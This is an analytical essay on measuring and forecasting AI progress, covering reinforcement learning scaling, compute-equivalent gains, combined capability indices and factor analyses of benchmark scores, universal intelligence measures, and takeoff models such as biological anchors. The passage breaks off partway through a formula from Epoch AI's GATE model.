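Training at a fixed answer length helped most with science questions, while longer thinking helped most with contest mathematics. A reasoning model's gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster states both the task and the thinking budget.

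Training taught the model to make good use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long, so Ord's percentages don't show what share of the improvement would remain without training. His split is most useful for estimating costs, since a company pays for training once but pays for longer thinking with every answer.

### How slowly scores rise with reinforcement learning

Ord then examined what companies gain from more RL compute, starting with two graphs of o1's score on the AIME mathematics contest that OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord read each as covering a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%.

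The slope for RL compute was thus about half that for thinking, so ten times as much RL compute raises the score about as much as three times as much thinking. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI graph fits this fairly well, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord compared RL with pretraining using earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much computation per answer improves performance about as much as 100 times as much training. By this comparison, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase in RL, so ten times as much RL is equivalent to only about 2.2 times as much pretraining. Ord attributes this to RL extracting very little information from each operation. The model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas pretraining provides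 a correct next token at every position.

At first, scaling up RL was still worth the compute because companies used so little of it. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only 9%. If it already takes as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining compute. But a chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

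Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability after GPT-5 from RL that used little compute. His conversion is based on unlabelled graphs from one company and a single kind of mathematics contest, so it is at best a rule of thumb for similar tasks. Models have improved a great deal since he made that prediction, as their ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more RL.

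### Pretraining changes what reinforcement learning can add

Later measurements support the slow rise but not a fixed exchange rate between RL and pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes the pass rate R after RL compute C with an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at the halfway point and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Different RL methods have different ceilings, and some that look better at small scale end up worse with more compute, so the gain of one method over another depends on scale.

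The slope also depends on the starting model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and post-training. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on written human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before moving. Finally, they used RL on chess puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed number of points, and that number was larger for models pretrained on more games.

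They found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. If the pattern holds at larger scale, forecasters can't estimate separate multipliers for pretraining and RL and multiply them, because better pretraining increases the gains from the same RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites related experiments in which changing the pretraining text changed which behaviour RL later strengthened.

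The chess results also qualify Ord's pessimism about putting more compute into RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. But this comparison kept the model's size fixed, which limits what extra pretraining can achieve. A company with more compute would normally train a larger model.

The gain from RL also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Shen and colleagues measured the share of puzzles solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. RL clearly raised the one-attempt score at every model size they tested. For the larger models, the 16-attempt score hardly moved and sometimes fell slightly, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

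One explanation is that RL mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. Results on easy puzzles fit this explanation, since RL strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, RL also led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, though it reinforced some wrong moves.

### Mathematics training and other tasks

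Cheng and colleagues tested how RL on one subject affects performance on others. They trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but Qwen still did not improve on every task.

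When a score falls, the compute-equivalent gain on that task is below one, as if the model had been pretrained with less compute. A multiplier measured on mathematics does not capture such losses, and in this case it would not predict the direction of the change.

Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after the training to see where the losses come from. The average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of its new answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, since the original model might have used them in a larger sample.

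They explain the pattern with a mathematical model in which RL keeps the strategies that training rewards, preserves their relative frequencies, and suppresses the rest. Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of problems, exhaustive search on 30% and a diagram on 20%, and training rewards only algebra and search. In the limit, it will use algebra 62.5% of the time, search 37.5% and diagrams never. It will then do better on new tasks that need algebra but fail any that need a diagram. Real training stops well short of this limit, but the example shows how the same training can help one task and harm another.

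Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

### Earlier additions, measured one benchmark at a time

In 2023, before o1, Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains for some of the techniques used in reasoning models. They relied mostly on comparisons in published papers. If a small model with an added technique beats a larger model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. For example, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model beat the 175-billion-parameter version on word problems when a second model, trained to spot correct solutions, chose the best of 100 attempts. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train.

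They found gains above 5 for most of the techniques they studied and above 20 for many, usually for less than 1% of the original training compute. But most techniques tested on several benchmarks had a wide range:

| Technique | Smaller gain | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model solved examples | About 2 on everyday physics questions | More than 26 on a mixed language test |
| Asking it to reason step by step | About 9 on mathematical word problems | More than 67 on a puzzle about joining letters |
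| Letting it look up similar text | Almost none on two text collections | 43 on Wikipedia text |
| Letting it browse the web | About 13 on long answers | More than 220 on a test of truthfulness, when it also picks the best of several answers |

These estimates are probably too high, because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks where their technique does best. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation for step-by-step reasoning with newer models. The techniques also increased the compute needed for each answer, by about 10 times for step-by-step reasoning and 200 times for choosing among 100 attempts. So developers were already using more compute per answer in place of training compute before reasoning models existed.

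Techniques with narrow gains might add up to broad progress if each helps with a different task. Davidson and colleagues suggested studying this but had little data on combining techniques. They expected diminishing returns when several techniques target the same task.

### Can all of this count as efficiency?

The changes that Byrnes does not count as efficiency are the last of five kinds of progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

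| Kind of change | Examples | Size, according to the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimiser | About 10x since 2018, besides the transformer |
| Longer inputs | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster programs, lower numerical precision | Perhaps 20x over a careless first version |
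| Data | Expert-written examples, output from larger models | Important, no overall figure |
| Changes "not really quantifiable" as efficiency | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | No figure |

These kinds of improvement differ in how evenly they help across tasks. A faster program for the same arithmetic produces the same model at lower cost, so it helps every task equally, though its gains are limited because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. The ability to handle longer inputs helps a great deal with a task that involves a whole book, but hardly at all with a one-line question.

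A reader of the essay replied that reasoning and training on human feedback do have an efficiency value, since a small model with them can match a larger one without them on benchmarks. The reader also wrote that RL had enabled models to do advanced mathematics and programming that were far beyond GPT-3 and GPT-4. This weakens the first point, because a gain has no finite value on a task that the older design could never do. Byrnes answered that he was examining two specific claims of rapid progress, Epoch AI's and Amodei's, and that neither seemed to include these changes.

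The reply is right that these changes can be quantified. Examples include Ho and Berg's estimate for reasoning models and the 2023 estimates for other techniques. But each estimate is specific to one benchmark and one set of comparison models.

Another response, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that Byrnes's figures are too low even for ordinary pretraining. It compares three families of models and finds a gain of more than 10 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, without distillation or synthetic data. This reasonably challenges his estimate of total progress, but a gain on HellaSwag may not carry over to other tests.

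### Data aimed at particular tasks

Developers increasingly choose training data for the tasks they want a model to do well. They generate synthetic text, build RL environments (sets of tasks with a program that scores the result), and pay experts to write examples. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments, and the data supplier Surge AI had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

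Such data produces uneven gains even if the architecture and learning algorithm stay the same. Training on a thousand programming environments improves programming, and any improvement in poetry is a by-product. Byrnes expects better data to raise benchmark scores and improve performance in applications without necessarily improving prediction of general text. An estimate of progress based on loss could then miss much of the benefit, while one based on a coding test could overstate the gains on other tasks.

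Distillation from a larger model reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the training compute. This is a gain of more than 30-fold if BERT's own training is excluded, but the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. The saving therefore doesn't show that a developer could use distillation to train a model 30 times more powerful than BERT.

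Data and algorithms are also hard to separate. The reader who replied to Byrnes pointed out that checkable problems are of little use without RL, and that RL needs such problems to train on. When a company releases a model that is much better at programming, the model's coding score reflects the training method, the environments and the decision to spend money on programming. If the company had spent the same money on environments for another subject, the same method would probably have produced its largest gain there.

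## Measuring capability with a single score

The gains from a new design differ between benchmarks, so a forecaster who wants one multiplier needs a single measure of capability. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because every early model scores zero on a test hard enough for today's models, while almost all new models get full marks on the tests that separated the early ones. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale.

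### Fitting the scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives every model m a capability C_m, and every benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. It then assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is how quickly scores rise around that point, so a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope.

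The fitted capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. If the difficulty were 4, it would predict 1% and 6%, so the benchmark would hardly separate the two models.

The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. From these scores alone, they estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce the scores with the smallest squared error. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests, because those models' scores show which test is harder.

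The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated successor, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says combines 41 benchmarks. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on the sigmoid being the right curve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same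 increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

The benchmarks' weights depend on which benchmarks are included, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its influence without changing any questions or answers. The pool also contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a model that improved only at finding security flaws would barely move the general index. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a separate cyber score, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*.

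### How well it predicts

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the predictions account for. The average R² in the Rosetta Stone work was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is a good fit given that each model gets only one number. But the formula has about 250 adjustable values, and the researchers calculated R² on the same scores they had used to set those values.

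Time horizons provide a better check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model's fitted success rate is 50%. According to the launch discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, METR's tasks were not an input to the index.

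The Rosetta Stone researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models with a known horizon and tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, using

horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Most single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond, the science test, reached 0.75, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon, even though it consists of software tasks, like most of METR's.

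An R² of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds because capability scores and horizons both rose steeply over the same years, and any two quantities that do so will correlate. It is good evidence that newer models are better at both. It is much weaker evidence that the higher-scoring of two models released in the same month has the longer horizon, which is what a user would most want to know.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about correlations between benchmarks. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, and it is nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same subject (0.79). But METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

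### Time horizons as a scale

Unlike the index, a horizon has a unit that people understand. An employer can learn something from "completes half of the two-hour software tasks" alone, but needs another score for comparison to make use of "scores 150."

Scoring a system by task length requires the extra assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for the machine. This seems roughly true of language models on METR's tasks. It is false for calculators and for chess engines, which win games that take people hours but can't do any of METR's five-minute tasks. A future design might finish some week-long tasks but fail at many ten-minute ones, so no single length would describe its ability. METR could still calculate a 50% point for it, but that point would mostly reflect the mix of tasks in the test.

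### Where the single score misses

The largest errors in the Rosetta Stone fit differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google more for images.

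Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude score higher on software benchmarks than their general score implies. Claude's underperformance in mathematics may be shrinking, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software can't be used to test whether some abilities have grown faster than others, because Epoch AI scales each score to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If mathematics had improved twice as fast as everything else for three years, the mathematics score would not show it. The score can still show one company's models pulling ahead in mathematics, or a sudden jump.

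### One factor or several?

Psychologists' standard method for estimating how many abilities lie behind a set of test scores is factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis. Both methods find the weighted combination of tests that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. If the first combination accounted for all the variation, you could work out a model's results on every test from its result on any one of them. If twelve tests were unrelated, the first combination would account for only about a twelfth of the variation.

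*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors of moderate size. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one large factor and a much weaker second one. Most later studies also found one large factor. They include *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). Two more, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), came out of projects to build better tests. Epoch AI analysed the data behind its index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

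| Study | Data | Share of the largest factor | What the next factor picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% | Predicting text (31%), then reasoning (17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | Knowledge, reading and writing |
| Kearns | 19 reasoning tasks | 72% | Some of the harder tasks (16%) |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A large set of model answers | Almost 70% | Two smaller factors, unnamed |
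| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | None kept |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | None kept |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | Easy arithmetic and code against hard mathematics and science (7%) |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half | "Claudiness" |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Kearns divides by the variation that the tasks share and most of the others divide by the total variation. Still, the table shows broad agreement about the first factor and none about the second. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the two 2023 studies to data that did not meet the method's requirements. One requirement is that the tests cover all the relevant abilities of the population tested, and nobody knows which set of tests would do that for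 AI.

Epoch AI's second factor, the easiest to interpret, gives positive weight to tasks where a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative weight to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, hence the name. The factor is only borderline statistically significant, and the analysis fills many gaps in the data with estimates based on similar models.

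### How much of the factor is size and date?

Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a general factor may partly measure model size. The average correlation between Kearns's 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters in each model.

Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model had two factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, instead of one with 72%. He attributes the change to including size. But he had also stretched the scores near 0% and 100%, and an ordinary factor model he fitted to the stretched scores, without size, gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The stretching apparently broke up the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, however, a similar stretching raised the first factor's share from 75% to 92%. The apparent number of abilities therefore depends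 on the units used for the scores.

Many developers no longer publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Date alone accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share dropped from 75% to 60%, though the interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 points. The same correction lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%. Most of the common factor remains in both studies, so even among models of the same age, those that are better at one thing tend to be better at many others.

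Extra dimensions also add little to predictions for language models. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the others. On four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. With another family of statistical methods, which fitted the data less well, the plain average predicted better.

Krakauer claims that reasoning models broke up the general factor. One component accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A paradigm shift would have this effect if the new training method helped with some tasks more than others. However, four models are far too few to establish the claim, and when Krakauer added the models to the analysis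 one by one, the component's share never fell below 90%.

Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations between five benchmarks turn negative once the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation. Most of this negative correlation follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. Five remainders of similar size that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, regardless of the models.

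### The parallel with human intelligence tests

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence, g, contributes to performance on all of them. The first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40 to 60% of their variation. Krakauer separates two claims that often go under the same name. One is that the scores have a large common factor, which hardly anyone disputes. The other is that a single thing in the brain causes that factor, which psychologists have argued about for a century.

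Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how a common factor can arise without a common cause. Suppose a mind has no general ability, only a thousand independent abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 70% of them. Any two tests share many abilities, so their scores correlate at about 0.7. With 12 such tests, the first principal component accounts for 72.5% of the variation, which is about what researchers find for language models.

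Mixing test-takers who are at different stages can also produce a common factor. In a school with pupils from 5 to 15, height, vocabulary and running speed all rise together, and the first factor is essentially age. That factor describes the school well, but it doesn't explain how children learn words and would be no use for ranking adults. Training compute and release date could produce a common factor among language models in the same way.

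Epoch AI distinguishes two worlds that would produce the same benchmark data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one and the scores rise together. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for a contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agents and code did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

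To tell the two apart, a tester would need to find an unusual task that no developer had trained for and check whether the general factor predicts the results. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Epoch AI also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks where the best models fail, which would bias the answer.

### Systems missing from the data

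All the systems in these studies are language models. Nearly all are transformers trained on overlapping web text, and people chose the benchmarks to tell such models apart. Chess engines and protein-folding programs are absent because they can't take the tests, and they would fail nearly everything if Epoch AI included them. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field.

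Leaving out specialized systems such as chess engines can greatly affect the size of the first factor. Suppose five language models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a language test and the same on a chess test. The correlation between the tests is 1, and a single number describes each model perfectly. Now add a chess engine that scores 0 on language and 20 on chess. The correlation falls to about −0.5, turning a perfect general factor into a trade-off even though the other five systems haven't changed.

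People are a more realistic sixth system. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a project of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to place groups of people on Epoch AI's scale. A skilled generalist gets 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model gets 95%. On visual puzzles such as the early ARC-AGI tests, most people score near the top and many models do badly. A scale that gives each benchmark a single difficulty has to rank one of these tests as harder, and that ranking will be wrong for either the people or the models.

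The project replaced the single capability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Four dimensions predicted left-out scores far better than one did. The axes are less certain, because only 6% of the possible scores exist and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions about how people and successive models compare. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The reversal between people and models is more reliable evidence because it is visible in the raw scores.

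This is the closest available test of what happens to a single score when the data include a second kind of mind. A new paradigm could cause the same problem. The strong first factor among language models gives no reason to expect that the new systems will fit on the same line, and we won't know whether they do until they have taken the tests.

### Systems that nobody can rank without weights

In the human data, the Policy Lab project assumed an order between two groups only where one is surely at least as good as the other on every skill. It ranked a domain expert at or above a skilled generalist, and a committee at or above any one of its members. It assumed no order between a top performer and a committee of experts.

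Mathematicians call this a partial order. System A ranks above system B if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. If A is better on one task and B on another, neither ranks above the other. To rank them, someone has to choose how much weight each task gets, as in the earlier example with language and games. If A leads by 3 points on the first task and B leads by 2 on the second, A ranks higher only if the first task gets more than 40% of the weight.

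Clear rankings are common among language models from different years because scores on different tasks rise together. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at practically everything that either can attempt. If two systems' scores on 12 tasks were independent, the chance that one would win on all 12 would be 1 in 2,048. A single score therefore does little harm when comparing language models from different years. It does the most harm when comparing systems from different paradigms, because each may be far ahead on some tasks and the ranking then depends on how the tasks are weighted.

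### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

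A single score can rank agents only if it weights some environments more heavily than others. If every conceivable environment counted equally, all agents would have the same average score, because for each environment where an agent's behavior helps it, there would be another where the same behavior hurts it as much.

However, a program's length depends on the programming language, or in theory on the reference machine that runs it. Any two such machines can imitate each other with a translator program, so their values of K differ by at most the length of the translator. This difference is negligible for very long programs, but short programs have nearly all the weight in the sum, and a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the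 maximum. For example, a chess engine would score extremely well under a reference machine with chess built in as its shortest program.

A defender can reply that such machines are contrived and that a simple, natural one would give sensible rankings. Legg and Joel Veness built a practical approximation in 2011 using a tiny programming language, and it ranked several learning programs in roughly the expected order. But judging which machine is simple also requires a reference machine.

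A natural machine would also weight environments strangely for practical purposes. An environment with human clients who want a contract drafted takes an enormous program to simulate, so it would count for almost nothing. Most of what people use language models for would therefore add almost nothing to the models' scores. No program can calculate K in general, so testers can only approximate the measure by using a sample of environments.

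### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, whose ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared earlier, objects to measuring skill at all. As Krakauer summarises the argument, developers can buy skill on a benchmark with enough training data, without any general ability to reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some detail, his formula is

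intelligence = average over tasks of [weight × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the knowledge relevant to the task that a system starts with, and experience is what it takes in during practice. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test differs a lot from anything the system practised.

Chollet's measure of learning efficiency can reverse a ranking by skill, because self-play programs rate poorly on it even at games they dominate. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to master chess. A person who becomes a decent club player after a few thousand games is much weaker, but may well be the more efficient learner.

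The formula still contains weights, and Chollet accepts that intelligence is relative to a chosen range of tasks. He proposes a human range, with tests that rely only on basic knowledge people share, such as objects and counting. His exact definitions also use program lengths that nobody can compute. For a language model, it is unclear how much of its web-sized training text counts as experience with a given puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by counting the actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game, regardless of what the player learned before.

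Most forecasters ask how well a system will perform a task rather than how efficiently it learns. A company that replaces its accountants with software cares how well the software does accounts, however many examples it needed to learn. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency matters more for work that keeps changing, or where examples are scarce.

### The case for a general scale

Few people doubt that a human is more intelligent than a chimpanzee, even though they haven't agreed on how to weight different abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasized this comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet people build spacecraft and do algebra, which evolution never selected for. If modest changes to a brain brought advantages in so many unrelated fields, it seems reasonable to say they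 raised something general.

One reply is that most of the human advantage comes from culture. A person who grew up alone would not invent algebra or spacecraft. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as space and quantities, both groups were right about 68% of the time. On social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children scored 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. These results suggest that the early human advantage is a special talent for learning from others, which later lets people learn what others know. That talent may itself count as general ability, but a tester who used only the physical tests would have missed it.

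Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so their lack of it doesn't show how abruptly ability rises when it is the goal. AI developers work on useful skills directly and would notice much weaker versions first. This argument challenges the use of the comparison between chimpanzees and humans to predict a sudden jump in AI capability, but it mostly doesn't challenge the idea of a general scale.

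Humans don't outperform chimpanzees at every task either. A young chimpanzee named Ayumu remembered the positions of numbers flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second better than university students did. Later experiments suggested that people can match him with enough practice. Even if they couldn't, almost any sensible weighting of abilities would still put people far ahead overall.

Breadth and transfer are the best reasons to keep a general scale. A system that can do many kinds of work, and can use what it learned in one field to improve in another, will rate higher under nearly any weighting of tasks. Language models have some of both, since training on text also taught them to write programs that play games. But people and chimpanzees share most of their brain design, as large and small language models share most of theirs. Comparing people with chimpanzees therefore supports a common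 scale for related designs, but gives little evidence about where an unrelated design would fall on it.

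## How takeoff models represent a new design

A takeoff model forecasts when and how fast AI will automate work, based on progress in AI. It usually relies on a curve that converts effective compute into what AI can do, such as the share of work it can automate. A new design could raise effective compute or change the curve, but the best-known takeoff models mostly allow it only to raise effective compute.

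### A requirement fixed in 2020

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) set the pattern for later work on forecasting transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. As Epoch AI explains, the forecast depends on how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and on when someone will be able to afford it. Better algorithms affect only the second part, along with cheaper computation and larger budgets.

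For the first question, Cotra gave most weight to a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a human brain:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the network does in a second of thinking at human speed, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs. H is the length of an example, or roughly how long the network must act before it gets a useful signal about how well it did.

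Cotra's central values are 10^16 FLOP for F and 3 × 10^14 parameters for P. The largest uncertainty is H, which could be anything from one second to several years. The median requirement therefore ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, compared with about 10^23 for GPT-3. Cotra also considered three other anchors, based on evolution, the genome and a human lifetime.

In the forecast, the requirement then halves every two to three years as algorithms improve. This is a uniform multiplier because it shrinks the whole product by the same factor, whichever part a new idea improves. A new design might instead shorten H for only some skills. Suppose a skill used to give feedback once a year, and the new design could learn it from hourly signals. H would fall by a factor of 8,760 for that skill but stay the same for a skill that already gives feedback every second.

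A multiplier also can't represent the discovery of a new design if the algorithms of 2020 would never produce transformative AI at any scale. Suppose a forecaster gives that possibility a 10% chance. Making algorithms a thousand times more efficient reduces a requirement of 10^35 FLOP to 10^32, but it leaves an infinite requirement infinite. To lower the 10%, the forecaster has to separately estimate the chance that someone finds a design that works. Cotra distinguishes the chance of a breakthrough from steady, incremental progress, and only the latter is naturally expressed as a rate.

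One critic asked what a requirement in 2020 operations means if 2020 algorithms stop improving before they reach the goal. Defenders of the framework replied that 10^35 operations would probably be enough, and that each new generation of algorithms should beat the last by a ratio that forecasters can extrapolate. The first reply gives the unit a meaning, but nobody can test whether 10^35 operations would be enough. The second assumes that generations of algorithms differ by a single ratio, which holds only if their scaling curves have similar shapes.

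Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the forecast as having impressively accurate premises but a conclusion twenty years too late. That verdict is partly premature, since transformative AI has not arrived, but the assumed rate of algorithmic progress does make a large difference. A compute requirement that halves every two and a half years falls 16-fold in a decade, while one that halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, falls about 33,000-fold. Neither rate shows which tasks become feasible first.

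### From some tasks to all tasks

Cotra expected AI to do useful work long before it was transformative. Models trained on short-horizon problems could probably take over more than 5% of paid work, such as answering customer service calls or writing routine code. The speed of takeoff depends largely on how much further AI has to go from there.

Davidson's 2023 report explicitly quantified the gap in effective compute between AI that can automate 20% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them. He used Cotra's method to estimate the compute required for full automation and divided AI research into many tasks. As AI automates more of them, research speeds up, software becomes more efficient, and effective compute grows faster. A small gap therefore means a fast takeoff. Davidson assumed no new paradigms, so his gap describes current methods scaled up.

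Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts the same idea into a model of the whole economy. Software efficiency S starts at 1 and grows according to

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

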